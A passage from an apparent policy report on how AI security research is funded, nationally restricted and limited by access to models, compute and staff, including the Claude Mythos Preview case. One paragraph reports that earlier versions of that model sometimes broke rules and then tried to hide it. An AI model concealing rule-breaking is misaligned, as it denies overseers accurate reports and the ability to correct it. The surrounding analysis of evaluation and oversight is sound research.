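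The source of the money does not show who does the research. In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) examined US federal grants from 2017 to May 2023 and found that industry received 23% of the grants for AI, compared with 6% in all other fields combined. Most of these grants to industry did not go to large AI developers. Among the companies whose size they could establish, 78% had 100 employees or fewer.

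News reports can lead readers to make the same kind of mistake. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists the parts of Britain's October 2026 package and adds that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses the year before. Computing and infrastructure made up 58% of those expenses, and much of that was for training models and serving customers.

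### A rough estimate

A fairer comparison would count one year of AI security research on each side. Anthropic is the best starting point for estimating what firms spend because it has published its computing costs, its headcount and a safety share. The other figures in the estimate are assumptions, and the table gives a low and a high value for each.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost, first half of 2026 doubled | $17.9bn | $17.9bn |
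| Share used for research and development (assumed) | 30% | 60% |
| Safety share of that computing | 6% | 6% |
| **Computing for safety work** | **$0.32bn** | **$0.64bn** |
| Share of about 5,300 staff doing safety or security research (assumed) | 5% | 15% |
| Yearly cost per person (assumed) | $0.5m | $1m |
| **Staff for safety and security research** | **$0.13bn** | **$0.80bn** |
| Part of the two sums that is AI security research (assumed) | 15% | 60% |
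| **Anthropic's AI security research** | **$0.07bn** | **$0.86bn** |
| Five frontier developers as a multiple of Anthropic (assumed) | 2 | 5 |
| **AI security research at the five developers** | **$0.14bn** | **$4.3bn** |

The half-year computing cost of $8.95 billion comes from The Indian Express' report on the public prospectus, and the headcount comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi. The cost per person starts above IFP's figure of $350,000 for government evaluators, because AI firms pay more.

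The multiple for the other developers is the roughest part of the estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Multiplying Anthropic's spending by five assumes that each of these developers spends as much on security research as Anthropic, while multiplying it by two assumes that the other four together spend only as much as Anthropic, for example because they devote a much smaller share of their resources to it. Microsoft is not in this group, so its research would add to the total.

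The British, American, Canadian and Australian institutes together have about $110 million a year. If 1% to 5% of the $3.3 billion in CSIS's comparison goes to AI security, that adds $33 million to $165 million. American defence and intelligence agencies might fund the equivalent of one to ten medium-sized projects at $21 million a year each, or $21 million to $210 million. Other governments and the EU might add $20 million to $150 million. The public total is roughly $180 million to $640 million, excluding classified work and AISI's extra £120 million. If 10% to 30% of the $200 million from philanthropies goes to security, governments and philanthropies together spend about $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion.

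At the extremes of these ranges, the firms spend between a fifth as much as governments and philanthropies and about 21 times as much. Either extreme would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. The geometric mean of each range (the square root of the low value times the high one) is about $770 million for the firms and $380 million for governments and philanthropies, a ratio of about two to one. A later disclosure could easily move that ratio to five to one or to parity, but 400 to 1 is far outside the range.

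The most useful missing figure is the share of the firms' safety and security work that is security research. Raising the assumed share from 15% to 60% quadruples the firms' estimated total. Varying the estimate for the other developers across its range changes the total by a factor of 2.5, and varying the staffing assumptions changes it by a factor of about two. The share of computing used for research has a smaller effect. In public funding, the largest unknown is American defence research.

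A breakdown of spending by who benefits would be more useful to governments than a total, because they could see which work is likely to continue without public money. Firms could outspend a government many times over and still neglect misuse against third parties, so even an exact ratio of private to public spending would not be enough for a government to decide how much to spend.

### What model credits are worth

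Firms make some of their contributions in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million of support, on top of its £100 million of public funding. According to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support.

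Such contributions are easy to mistake for cash. The summary of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* says that £200 million "will be invested" in the lab, but the article makes clear that this is the value of the credits. The credits and the public money total £300 million, two-thirds of it from firms.

The firms' share is smaller when the credits are valued at what they cost the donors. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026 were 55% of its revenue. Those costs include training new models, so serving customers probably cost less. If providing credits costs both firms at most 55% of list price, and all £200 million consists of credits at list price, the contribution costs them at most £110 million, or 52% of the combined total. At 20% of list price, it costs £40 million, or 29%.

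The extra cost to a donor of serving one more user depends on whether it has spare capacity. About 80% of Anthropic's computing commitments can't be cancelled or must be paid for regardless of use, according to The Indian Express. Giving a laboratory some of that capacity costs almost nothing if it would otherwise sit idle. But Anthropic expects the supply of computing to be the main limit on demand for advanced AI. When capacity is full, every free request displaces a paid one, and the list price is a fair measure of what the donor gives up.

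The credits' value to the laboratory depends partly on what it would otherwise have spent on model use. If it would have spent £50 million of its own money, the credits free that money for other purposes. The remaining £150 million in credits still allows experiments that it would not otherwise have run, but the laboratory can't use them to pay biologists or buy equipment. A donor can also change how much research a credit buys by changing its prices. Governments should therefore list credits separately from cash and record how much the recipient used, at what price, and when the rest expires.

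Credits can also make a laboratory dependent on the donor. Researchers build software and working methods around a particular model, and when the credits run out they must pay the full price or redo some of the work. The conflict of interest is fairly mild for a laboratory that develops vaccines, but would be more serious for an institute whose job is to find faults in the donor's models.

The British government and its donors are already close. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser. This closeness is a good reason to publish the terms of the agreement, though it isn't evidence of improper influence. The lab has some protection against depending on one company, because it will have credits from two competing firms and plans to work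 with Google DeepMind and the biology company Basecamp Research. It could strengthen that protection by repeating important results on a second firm's model.

### A few donors

Philanthropy is small beside the likely spending of firms, but it matters more to independent researchers than its size suggests. The Paris Peace Forum names the main donors, whose figures cover different periods and purposes:

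| Donor | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $330m by 2023; about $40m expected from a 2025 call | Grants on AI risk; technical AI safety research |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $204m to June 2026, including over $50m in 2025 | Reducing AI risk, including gifts that other donors make on its advice |
| Schmidt Sciences | $125m over five years | Research on making AI benefit society |
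| Hewlett Foundation | $100m over five years from 2026 | Technology and security, starting with protection of critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats |

Most of this money comes from the United States and Britain. According to the Forum, no foundation in continental Europe or Japan funds technical AI safety or security research at scale. There are also fewer independent decisions than donors, because Longview advises other donors on where to give. Its $50 million in 2025 would be a quarter of the $200 million a year that the Forum attributes to all philanthropies.

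Little of the earlier funding went to research on how attackers could use AI in cyberspace. The most important change is the Hewlett Foundation's July 2026 pledge of $20 million a year. That is slightly more per year than the foundation's previous cybersecurity programme, which gave $160 million over ten years, but it covers more than AI, so only part of it will fund AI security research.

When the FTX research fund collapsed in 2022, its grantees suddenly lost their support, which showed the risk of relying on so few donors. The fund had been committing about $40 million a year, roughly the size of Coefficient's 2025 call. All of that money depended on one company, so the fund was a less secure second source than it had seemed.

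A donor can leave a funding gap without collapsing. Hewlett closed its earlier cybersecurity programme in 2023 as planned, and nobody replaced it at the same scale, even though researchers had more warning than FTX's grantees did. A government that counts on philanthropic partners should find out how much of the promised money is already in the bank, and decide in advance which projects it would continue if the largest donor left.

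Anthropic's stock-market listing may soon bring in new donors. Its employees have pledged shares to charity, and thezvi reports that the company has created a class of voting shares largely in proportion to those pledges. If some of the proceeds go to AI security research, the field will have more money and more people deciding how to spend it. But much of that money would depend on one AI company's share price, at least until the charities sell the shares. The recipients might also find it awkward to publish research that damages the company.

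## How national control limits joint research

Even a well-funded joint project has to comply with national rules on who may apply, who may see the data, who owns the results and what may cross a border. These rules are easy to defend for attack code or the layout of a power grid, but less so for methods that researchers intend to publish. Several of them nevertheless apply to a whole subject, including both kinds of material.

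### Who may apply

Under Article 22 of Regulation 2021/695 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex 2025), the EU's Horizon Europe programme is open by default to organisations from any country. A project group must normally include one member from an EU state and two more from different EU or associated countries. Associated countries, such as Britain and Canada, are outside the EU but take part under an agreement. An American university can usually join, but it pays its own costs unless the European Commission makes an exception, for example because the project could not go ahead without it.

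Article 22(5) allows tighter rules for work related to the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". The Commission can restrict a call for such work to EU members, or to EU members and other countries it names. In exceptional cases, it can also exclude companies inside the EU controlled by a non-associated country or by a firm from one. The Munich subsidiary of an American AI developer could then be ineligible even if all its researchers were German.

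The Commission has applied the clause to AI security. The European Research Council's *List of restricted topics in the HE main 2026-2027 WP* (2026) includes two relevant topics, SecureAI, which covers the security, privacy and robustness of AI models, and another on tools for secure software and hardware. Both are open only to organisations from the EU, the European Economic Area and associated countries. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026), which runs the call, accepted proposals until 15 September.

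These limits exclude American and Chinese organisations, because neither country is associated, but let British ones in. This is a blunt way to choose partners for security research, because it depends on whether a country has an association agreement and takes no account of how far the EU trusts that country or what its researchers know. The idea of autonomy behind the clause is also very broad. CORDIS's *Open strategic autonomy, economic and research security in EU foreign policy* defines it as the ability to act without depending on other countries in strategically important areas, and its examples include food and media as well as defence.

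Non-EU governments can sometimes negotiate access to restricted calls. Research Professional News' *Non-EU countries’ promises around sensitive technology projects are under consideration* reports that, early in Horizon Europe, the Commission weighed promises from non-EU countries that wanted to take part in 21 space and quantum calls. The regulation also lets the Commission issue a joint call with a non-EU country, with a balanced panel of experts from both sides. Applicants to a joint call must still meet the Article 22 conditions, so for a restricted topic the Commission would have to name the partner country as eligible. A government that wants its researchers included should therefore negotiate before the Commission publishes the call.

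### Who may see the data

A Horizon project that uses or produces classified information needs security clearances for its staff or premises before that work starts. If some of the research takes place in a non-EU country, the EU must also have a security agreement with that country. Grants normally have to be signed within eight months of the deadline, which for SecureAI means mid-May 2027. The Commission may take longer when a proposal needs security scrutiny, so a team that can do without classified material may save months.

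The US government has classified its own testing of AI models' cyber capabilities. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing these capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The scheme is voluntary for developers, who can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

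The order directs officials to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not define that phrase. It does not mention allied governments or forbid sharing the results with them, but a British or Canadian institute has no right to see them and would have to rely on existing intelligence ties. A university researcher without a clearance is in an even weaker position.

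Some of this secrecy is justified. Developers could train their models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and a detailed account of the attacks that most worry the NSA would help attackers. But secrecy also makes results hard to compare. Suppose AISI finds that a model completes a simulated attack in three attempts out of ten, while the NSA's secret test gives eight out of ten. Unless AISI knows how the NSA set up its test, it cannot tell whether the NSA got better performance from the model or used an easier target. Publishing the score and an outline of the method, but not the tasks, would solve part of the problem.

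An intelligence agency can also support open research, as Canada's does through its joint grants with the national research council.

### Who owns the results

Organisations in a Horizon project own the results they produce. Partners who produce a result together own it jointly if they cannot separate their contributions. Partners can use each other's results free of charge where they need them for their own part of the project.

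National control can also affect the sale of research results. The grant agreement can give the Commission a right to object if an EU-funded partner plans to transfer a result, or license it exclusively, to an organisation in a non-associated country against the EU's interests. Suppose an Estonian start-up develops a tool that detects attempts to steal model weights, and a Californian AI developer wants to buy it. The Commission could object to the sale, but the developer could still use the tool under an ordinary non-exclusive licence, which the clause does not cover. The rule therefore protects European ownership more than it restricts who benefits. It may also discourage start-ups from taking EU funding if their investors hope for an American buyer.

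Partners must publish their results as soon as feasible, subject to security rules and intellectual property rights. Any partner can object if it shows that publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests in its own results or in what it brought to the project. A firm that contributes an AI model could therefore try to hold up a paper about a security flaw in it. The others can publish once they have taken steps to protect the firm's interests, but the text on EUR-Lex does not specify those steps. The partners should agree at the start how long the firm has to fix a flaw before they publish.

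### What may cross a border

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and know-how to other countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks that researchers commonly face. American researchers may have to consult the Commerce Control List, which covers items such as encryption software. Universities may ask staff to check whether foreign partners are on sanctions lists or have military links, and to consider whether anyone could misuse the findings. Companies also face investment rules, including reviews by the US committee that examines foreign investments for security risks.

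A project can break American export rules without sending anything abroad, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The rules have long exempted research that scientists are free to publish. If a sponsor insists on a right to block publication, the project can lose its exemption, and foreign members of the team may then need licences.

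Most of these checks cover who the partner is and whether an item is on a list. According to Bucknall and colleagues, few take account of the particular technology, so they offer little help in deciding whether a given AI safety method is dangerous to share. Outsiders can also see little of how governments manage such risks between themselves.

American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and in AI safety China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent partner. As of April 2025, the two governments cooperated much less, mainly through a dialogue on AI in Geneva and an agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Most contact would therefore continue if a government stopped its own institute from working with Chinese counterparts but did not also restrict universities.

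Restricting universities and companies has a drawback, as Microsoft's research laboratory in China illustrates. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a way of building neural networks that greatly advanced AI worldwide. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The laboratory produced knowledge that everyone could use and also helped to develop a competitor's industry. It would have been hard to gain the knowledge without helping the competitor.

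### Public money for domestic firms

A government can also limit joint research by spending its money on domestic companies, even if it excludes no one. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund invests directly in British AI firms. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in HM Treasury's announcement that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Italy's 2025 AI law set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but the Paris Peace Forum notes that the money goes to companies as venture capital, not to open research. Japan's institute opened its model-testing exercises to domestic security firms in January 2026.

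When a government invests in a company instead of awarding a research grant, the company decides what to study and can keep the findings to itself. The investment may well give the country better security products, but it adds little to the evidence that other governments can check.

It is also hard to say which companies are domestic. A firm may have a London head office, American investors and a product built on an American model. If the model's developer withdraws it, the product stops working, no matter where the firm is registered. A government that wants independence should ask what the company could still do without its foreign suppliers.

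Buying domestic can also mean accepting a worse product. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) examined 22 decisions by European public bodies to move away from standard software. Before 2020 these bodies mostly cited cost and the risk of being tied to one supplier, while later they mostly cited sovereignty. Sarkar also analysed over 700 online comments and found that people who wanted European software for such reasons would accept some loss of function. The cases were not a random sample, but they point to a danger for security research, since a domestic tool that has had less testing may also be less secure.

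### Europe's dependence on foreign models and evaluators

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) treats dependence as a security problem in its own right. Companies outside the EU develop most frontier AI capabilities and often decide who in Europe can use them, without explaining their criteria. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are also outside the EU, so Europe depends on others for both the models and independent evidence about them.

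The plan has a separate measure for each problem:

- **Evaluation:** The Commission will support a European capacity for evaluating models, including their cyber capabilities, in 2027. It will also propose criteria for outside evaluators.
- **Access:** By the end of 2026 it will publish guidance on how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The guidance will include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access.
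- **Testing in use:** A secure platform will let public authorities and infrastructure operators try out AI for cyber defence.
- **European models:** The Commission wants the EU to build its own frontier AI, and supports several projects to that end.

The access measures are the weakest part. The guidance creates no new obligations for developers, and users of the testing platform must arrange their own access to a model and cover their own costs. The guidance can help organisations prepare for a foreign developer cutting off Europe's access, but it can't replace the model. Organisations could run open models themselves instead, though these may be less capable.

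A European frontier model would address the problem more fully, but the Commission puts the investment needed at hundreds of billions of euros, which public money can only partly cover. Evaluation costs far less. Europe could afford a capable evaluation institute even if it cost several times the $84 million a year that IFP estimated for an American one.

Unlike most governments, the EU can also enforce rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission has had this power under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. If the developer of a model that poses systemic risks breaks the rules on reducing them, the Commission can request access to evaluate the model, fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or have the model taken off the European market. The EU can therefore learn about foreign models without relying entirely on goodwill. A small country with the same law would have less leverage,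 because a developer could more easily give up its market.

It is less clear how much of this will help independent researchers. In July, the Paris Peace Forum could not tell whether the new instruments would fund such researchers or only regulatory testing and practical deployment. The plan does call for cooperation with "like-minded partners" on evaluation methods, through the G7 and the international network of AI institutes. That aim is in tension with the SecureAI restriction, which excludes organisations from the United States, a G7 partner with some of the most relevant expertise.

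### When the limits are worth their cost

The best argument for national limits is that some knowledge is dangerous if it leaks. To estimate how much harm an AI-assisted attack could do to a country's infrastructure, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail, including its weak points. Each additional partner makes a leak of those details more likely.

Research on AI security can also help attackers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and that anyone else can use the same techniques to make the model more capable. In an early example, telling language models to "think step by step" significantly improved their results on many tasks. A country that is ahead has reason to keep such techniques from a rival, even if the project that produced them was purely defensive.

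A partner may also withdraw in a crisis. The European Commission warns that Europe is bound to remain a "vulnerable user" of systems that others can suddenly switch off. This risk is a good reason to have domestic staff, computing and at least one usable model, but a much weaker reason to keep foreigners out of a research project. If an American partner leaves a project halfway through, the Europeans keep the published results and whatever skills they gained, which is more than they would have had without the partner.

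National control can also mean paying for the same work several times. If four institutes each spend $5 million building a similar cyber test, they spend $20 million in total, when one shared test might have cost $5 million plus some coordination. The main benefit of this replication is that independent teams can catch each other's mistakes, but they can only do so if they can compare their methods and results, and classification often prevents that.

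Separate research also leaves gaps in the evidence. One respondent to the Paris Peace Forum's consultation, from an international organisation in France, complained that tests and datasets mostly reflect English and the richer countries, and so underestimate risks elsewhere. Researchers in the countries concerned are best placed to fix this, but they often have the smallest budgets. Limits on sharing hurt small states most, because institutes the size of Canada's or Australia's need other countries' results and may have no findings at all without them. Large countries that keep their findings secret also lose some outside scrutiny.

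On balance, there is a strong case for restricting access to particular secrets but a weak one for restricting whole subjects. Clearances and export licences can protect infrastructure data, working attacks and the most powerful ways of getting dangerous behaviour out of a model. Research on the general robustness of AI models is mostly meant for publication, so a blanket eligibility limit keeps out useful partners while protecting little that they could not later read in a journal. A funder could instead limit eligibility only for sensitive work packages.

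### What rivals could study together

Rivals have shared security technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues propose four risks to consider before cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance the most capable models everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by inserting a backdoor into shared software. They judge that shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems are easier to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations.

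Two projects show the difference. One is a common format for reporting AI incidents, which falls under protocols. The other is a joint test of whether a model can attack a realistic copy of a power grid.

| Risk | Common format for incident reports | Joint test of attacks on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Advances the best models everywhere | Low: it organises existing knowledge | Fairly low: the test does not improve a model, but gives developers a target |
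| Helps the rival more | Low: both sides get the same document | High: methods for getting the most out of a model also improve attacks |
| Exposes sensitive information | Low, if reports leave out details that others could exploit | High: a realistic copy needs details of a real grid |
| Gives the rival an opportunity to do harm | Low: neither side enters the other's systems | High: staff may need privileged access to the model and the test system |

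The incident format passes, although each side may still push for definitions that suit it, as states and companies have done with other international standards. The power-grid test fails on three of the four criteria. Some of the risk would disappear if the partners invented a grid and each tested only its own models, but they would still have to withhold their best techniques, which would make the results less informative. A better joint project might study how to tell whether a model was trained on the test questions, a problem that affects harmless tests as much as dangerous ones.

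These ratings are judgements, and the paper does not measure the risks or weigh them against the benefits. Protocols are low-risk partly because they contain what everyone already knows, so a funder that chose topics by risk alone would fund standards and very little new research.

Standards for protecting model weights are a harder case, but potentially more valuable. Rival countries could develop methods that let an outsider confirm that a laboratory protects its weights properly, without revealing the weights or the details of its defences. Both countries would benefit if criminals found it harder to steal a dangerous model. But each country's intelligence service may prefer the other's weights to stay poorly protected, and inspectors could learn about weaknesses while checking the defences. Work on the general standard looks acceptable if each country tests its own laboratories and keeps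 the results private.

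## How access to models, computing power and staff limits public research

Whatever its budget, a public institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees or, in some cases in the EU, the law requires the developer to allow it. The institute also needs enough computing power to find out what the model can do, and staff who know how to test it. If any of these is missing, the research may come too late or understate the danger.

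### What each level of access can show

How much access a researcher needs depends on the research question. If a researcher asks the public version of a model for help with 100 cyberattacks and it refuses 95 times, the result measures the model's safeguards. It is little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past them, or for a thief who copied the weights and retrained the model to stop refusing.

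| Access | What the tester gets | Security question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product with its safeguards | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help? |
| Restricted programme | A model that the developer offers only to vetted users | How much does the model help defenders find flaws in their own systems? |
| Unreleased version | A model before launch | Which new risks would a release bring, while there is still time to prevent them? |
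| Reduced safeguards | A model with filters off or refusals removed | What could an attacker do after defeating the safeguards? |
| Internal workings | The weights, or the model's internal activity as it runs | Does the model contain a backdoor or conceal what it is doing? |
| Company records | Logs, incident reports and security audits | Has the model already caused harm, and how well does the firm protect it? |

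A developer can combine these terms of access however it likes. An institute might get a model a month before launch but with every safeguard on. It could then test the safeguards but not measure the worst the model could do without them.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic describes its own tests of the model, includes evidence that normally only a developer can see. In rare cases during internal use, earlier versions broke rules and then tried to hide it. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during these episodes and found patterns associated with concealment, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds, nearly all with earlier versions, but outsiders who had only the finished model could not have checked that count.

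Deeper access also creates risks. An institute that holds a copy of a model without safeguards must protect it as carefully as the developer does. It can avoid this by testing on the developer's servers, but then the developer may be able to see the test questions.

### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Roughly 50 organisations received it at first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They mainly used it to find flaws in their own software, so most of this access served defence rather than independent research.

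Britain's access is the best documented. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI probably had the model before the announcement. The system card's section on outside testing does not name the testers, but its results for an early version closely match AISI's, including a failure on a simulation of industrial equipment.

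The evidence that the US cyber defence agency, CISA, had to wait for access to Mythos Preview comes from unnamed sources. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two who said that the agency lacked access, although the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment, though an Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities. A briefing would not have let the agency run its own tests. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) cited a US official and a second person who said in mid-June that CISA had received full access about a week earlier. If both reports are right, CISA waited about two months.

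It is unclear who was responsible for the delay. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that in April the White House and Anthropic were discussing terms for federal agencies. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", but this barred it only from Pentagon contracts, and even the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, used the model. The label is therefore a poor explanation for CISA's wait. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, which may have slowed it. According to Defense One's official, the agency still had no clear instructions from the White House on how to use the model when it got access.

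The White House also seems to have influenced which companies got Anthropic's Mythos model. At the end of April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). One reported objection was a lack of computing power. Anthropic disputed this, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It said later rounds would give priority to safety testers, among others.

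Australia's case is weaker evidence that small budgets prevent institutes from getting access to models. The article in Pearls and Irritations that credited Britain's early access to its funding also complained that Australia had "no such opportunity" to test Mythos Preview. But Australia's institute hardly existed at the time. On 25 May the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described it as "currently being established". Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* reports that the country's signals-intelligence agency welcomed access for "the Australian government" in June, but that doesn't establish that the institute itself received the model. Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, later said in *AI Safety Forum* that the institute had begun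 testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, but he did not say which models.

A developer's government can also cut off foreign testers against the developer's wishes. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer. Mythos Preview stayed available, but a British or Australian team testing Mythos 5 would have had to stop that day.

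### What agreements promise and what the law can require

A government can sign an agreement with a developer without gaining any right to test its models. Australia and Anthropic signed one on 1 April, six days before the company announced Mythos Preview. The text provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's institute, but it is a statement of intent with no legal effect and commits neither side to any future arrangement (Australian Government, 2026). Anthropic made more specific promises in its own announcement, including to share its findings on new risks and take part in safety and security evaluations. But the agreement has no terms on which models Australia may test, when, or with which safeguards removed, so Australia couldn't have used it to demand access to Mythos Preview the following week.

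A statement of intent can start a working relationship, but testing a sensitive model requires more detailed terms:

- **Confidentiality:** The parties must decide who may see the model and the results. If only the institute may see them, it could find a serious danger and be unable to warn its own country's cyber agency or an allied institute.
- **Publication review:** The firm will usually want to read a draft first, to remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers. A deadline for comments costs the institute some time, whereas a veto lets the firm suppress an embarrassing result.
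- **Withdrawal:** Under a voluntary agreement, a firm can simply decline to provide its next model. An institute that fears this may soften its criticism, even if the firm never makes a threat.

Independent researchers have even less secure access to models. The Paris Peace Forum finds that access has improved mainly for a small group of national bodies and approved evaluators, while everyone else depends on arrangements that developers can end.

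The European Commission has been able to compel access to general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer obeys the law when the developer's documents are not enough to judge. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

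These powers are most useful against an uncooperative firm, but they don't replace voluntary access. They mainly cover models that a firm already offers in the EU, so a developer can keep its most dangerous model outside it. Access goes to the regulator and the experts it appoints, so a university can't use the law for its own project. A firm that does only what the law requires may not help testers get the best performance out of its model. A government with these powers should still seek voluntary access before release, and use the law only if a firm refuses or withdraws.

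### How a small computing budget understates risk

AI models process text in small units called tokens, and testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied this limit and measured the cyber task horizon, defined here as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models had a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. An institute that could afford only the lower limit would therefore greatly underestimate the models' cyber capabilities.

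A low token limit also makes progress look slower. Over the past year of releases, the horizon rose about 60% faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens than at the lower limit. If it doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit, as AISI earlier estimated, it would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one.

Token limits distort test results most on long tasks. According to AISI, a model uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed limit therefore stops the model on the tasks that would reveal the most serious capabilities. No model finished AISI's 20-hour network attack task with fewer than 30 million tokens.

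UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the limit adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula:

success rate at limit *B* = success rate at limit *A* + *k* × log₂(*B*/*A*)

Here *k* is the gain in success rate each time the token limit doubles. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so *k* is about 5.4 percentage points. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens would add roughly another 5.4 points but could double the cost.

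Even a small institute can afford the higher limit for short tasks. In that study, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, running 78 tasks five times each would cost about $3,900. Very long tasks would cost much more. At $60 per 50 million tokens, an attempt that used a billion tokens would cost $1,200. Fifty such tasks with ten attempts each would cost $600,000 for one model, or about 12% of the Australian institute's yearly budget. The newest models may cost more per token, though prices for a given level of performance tend to fall.

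More computing power does not always improve a model's performance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period it examined, although that number has grown over time. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no such levelling off on simulated network attacks, where going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. The type of task may explain much of the difference. AISI found large gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, but none beyond the usual limit on a healthcare test.

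More computing power also can't fix a test that is too easy. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. Its success there may overstate what it could do against a well-defended company, even if the token limit understates its ability to attack a poorly defended one.

Low token limits are still useful. UK AISI keeps the 2.5 million token cap for tracking progress because newer models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. A small institute could run every model at a low limit for comparison, then use a much higher limit on the hardest tasks. It should publish both results and say whether performance was still rising when the tokens ran out. Otherwise, a funder can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a low token limit.

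Governments can also give researchers computing time. Roll Call reports that the House science committee voted 29 to 0 in favor of making the National AI Research Resource, a shared American computing and data service, permanent by law. But the Paris Peace Forum says that little public computing is set up for testing models under realistic conditions.

### Hiring and sharing staff

Public institutes compete with AI firms for the people who can run these tests. IFP argues that CAISI should pay its scientists and engineers at least at the top grade of the ordinary federal scale, and senior researchers more, which special federal hiring rules allow. IFP's estimate of about $350,000 a year per person is still well below the $500,000 to $1 million that a researcher plausibly costs a frontier developer. Matching the developers' spending for 20 people would cost CAISI an extra $3 million to $13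 million a year, while its whole appropriation for 2026 was at most $10 million.

Higher pay would solve only part of the problem. Research on AI-assisted attacks needs people who understand both machine learning and practical security, but the Paris Peace Forum finds that research funding and academic publishing still reward staying in one discipline. Large laboratories attract these people with better computing as well as better pay. The House bill on CAISI could also limit hiring by capping the number of "critical technical experts" the center may employ. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

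Secondments let an institute borrow specialists without having to match industry pay permanently. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federal agencies to borrow staff from universities and some non-profit organisations, and other agencies can lend people while continuing to pay them. IFP considers both arrangements too small to staff even its limited version of CAISI. Firms could also lend people with recent experience of frontier models, but these people should not evaluate their employer's models or see a rival's secrets, which rules out much of the work the institute would want them to do.

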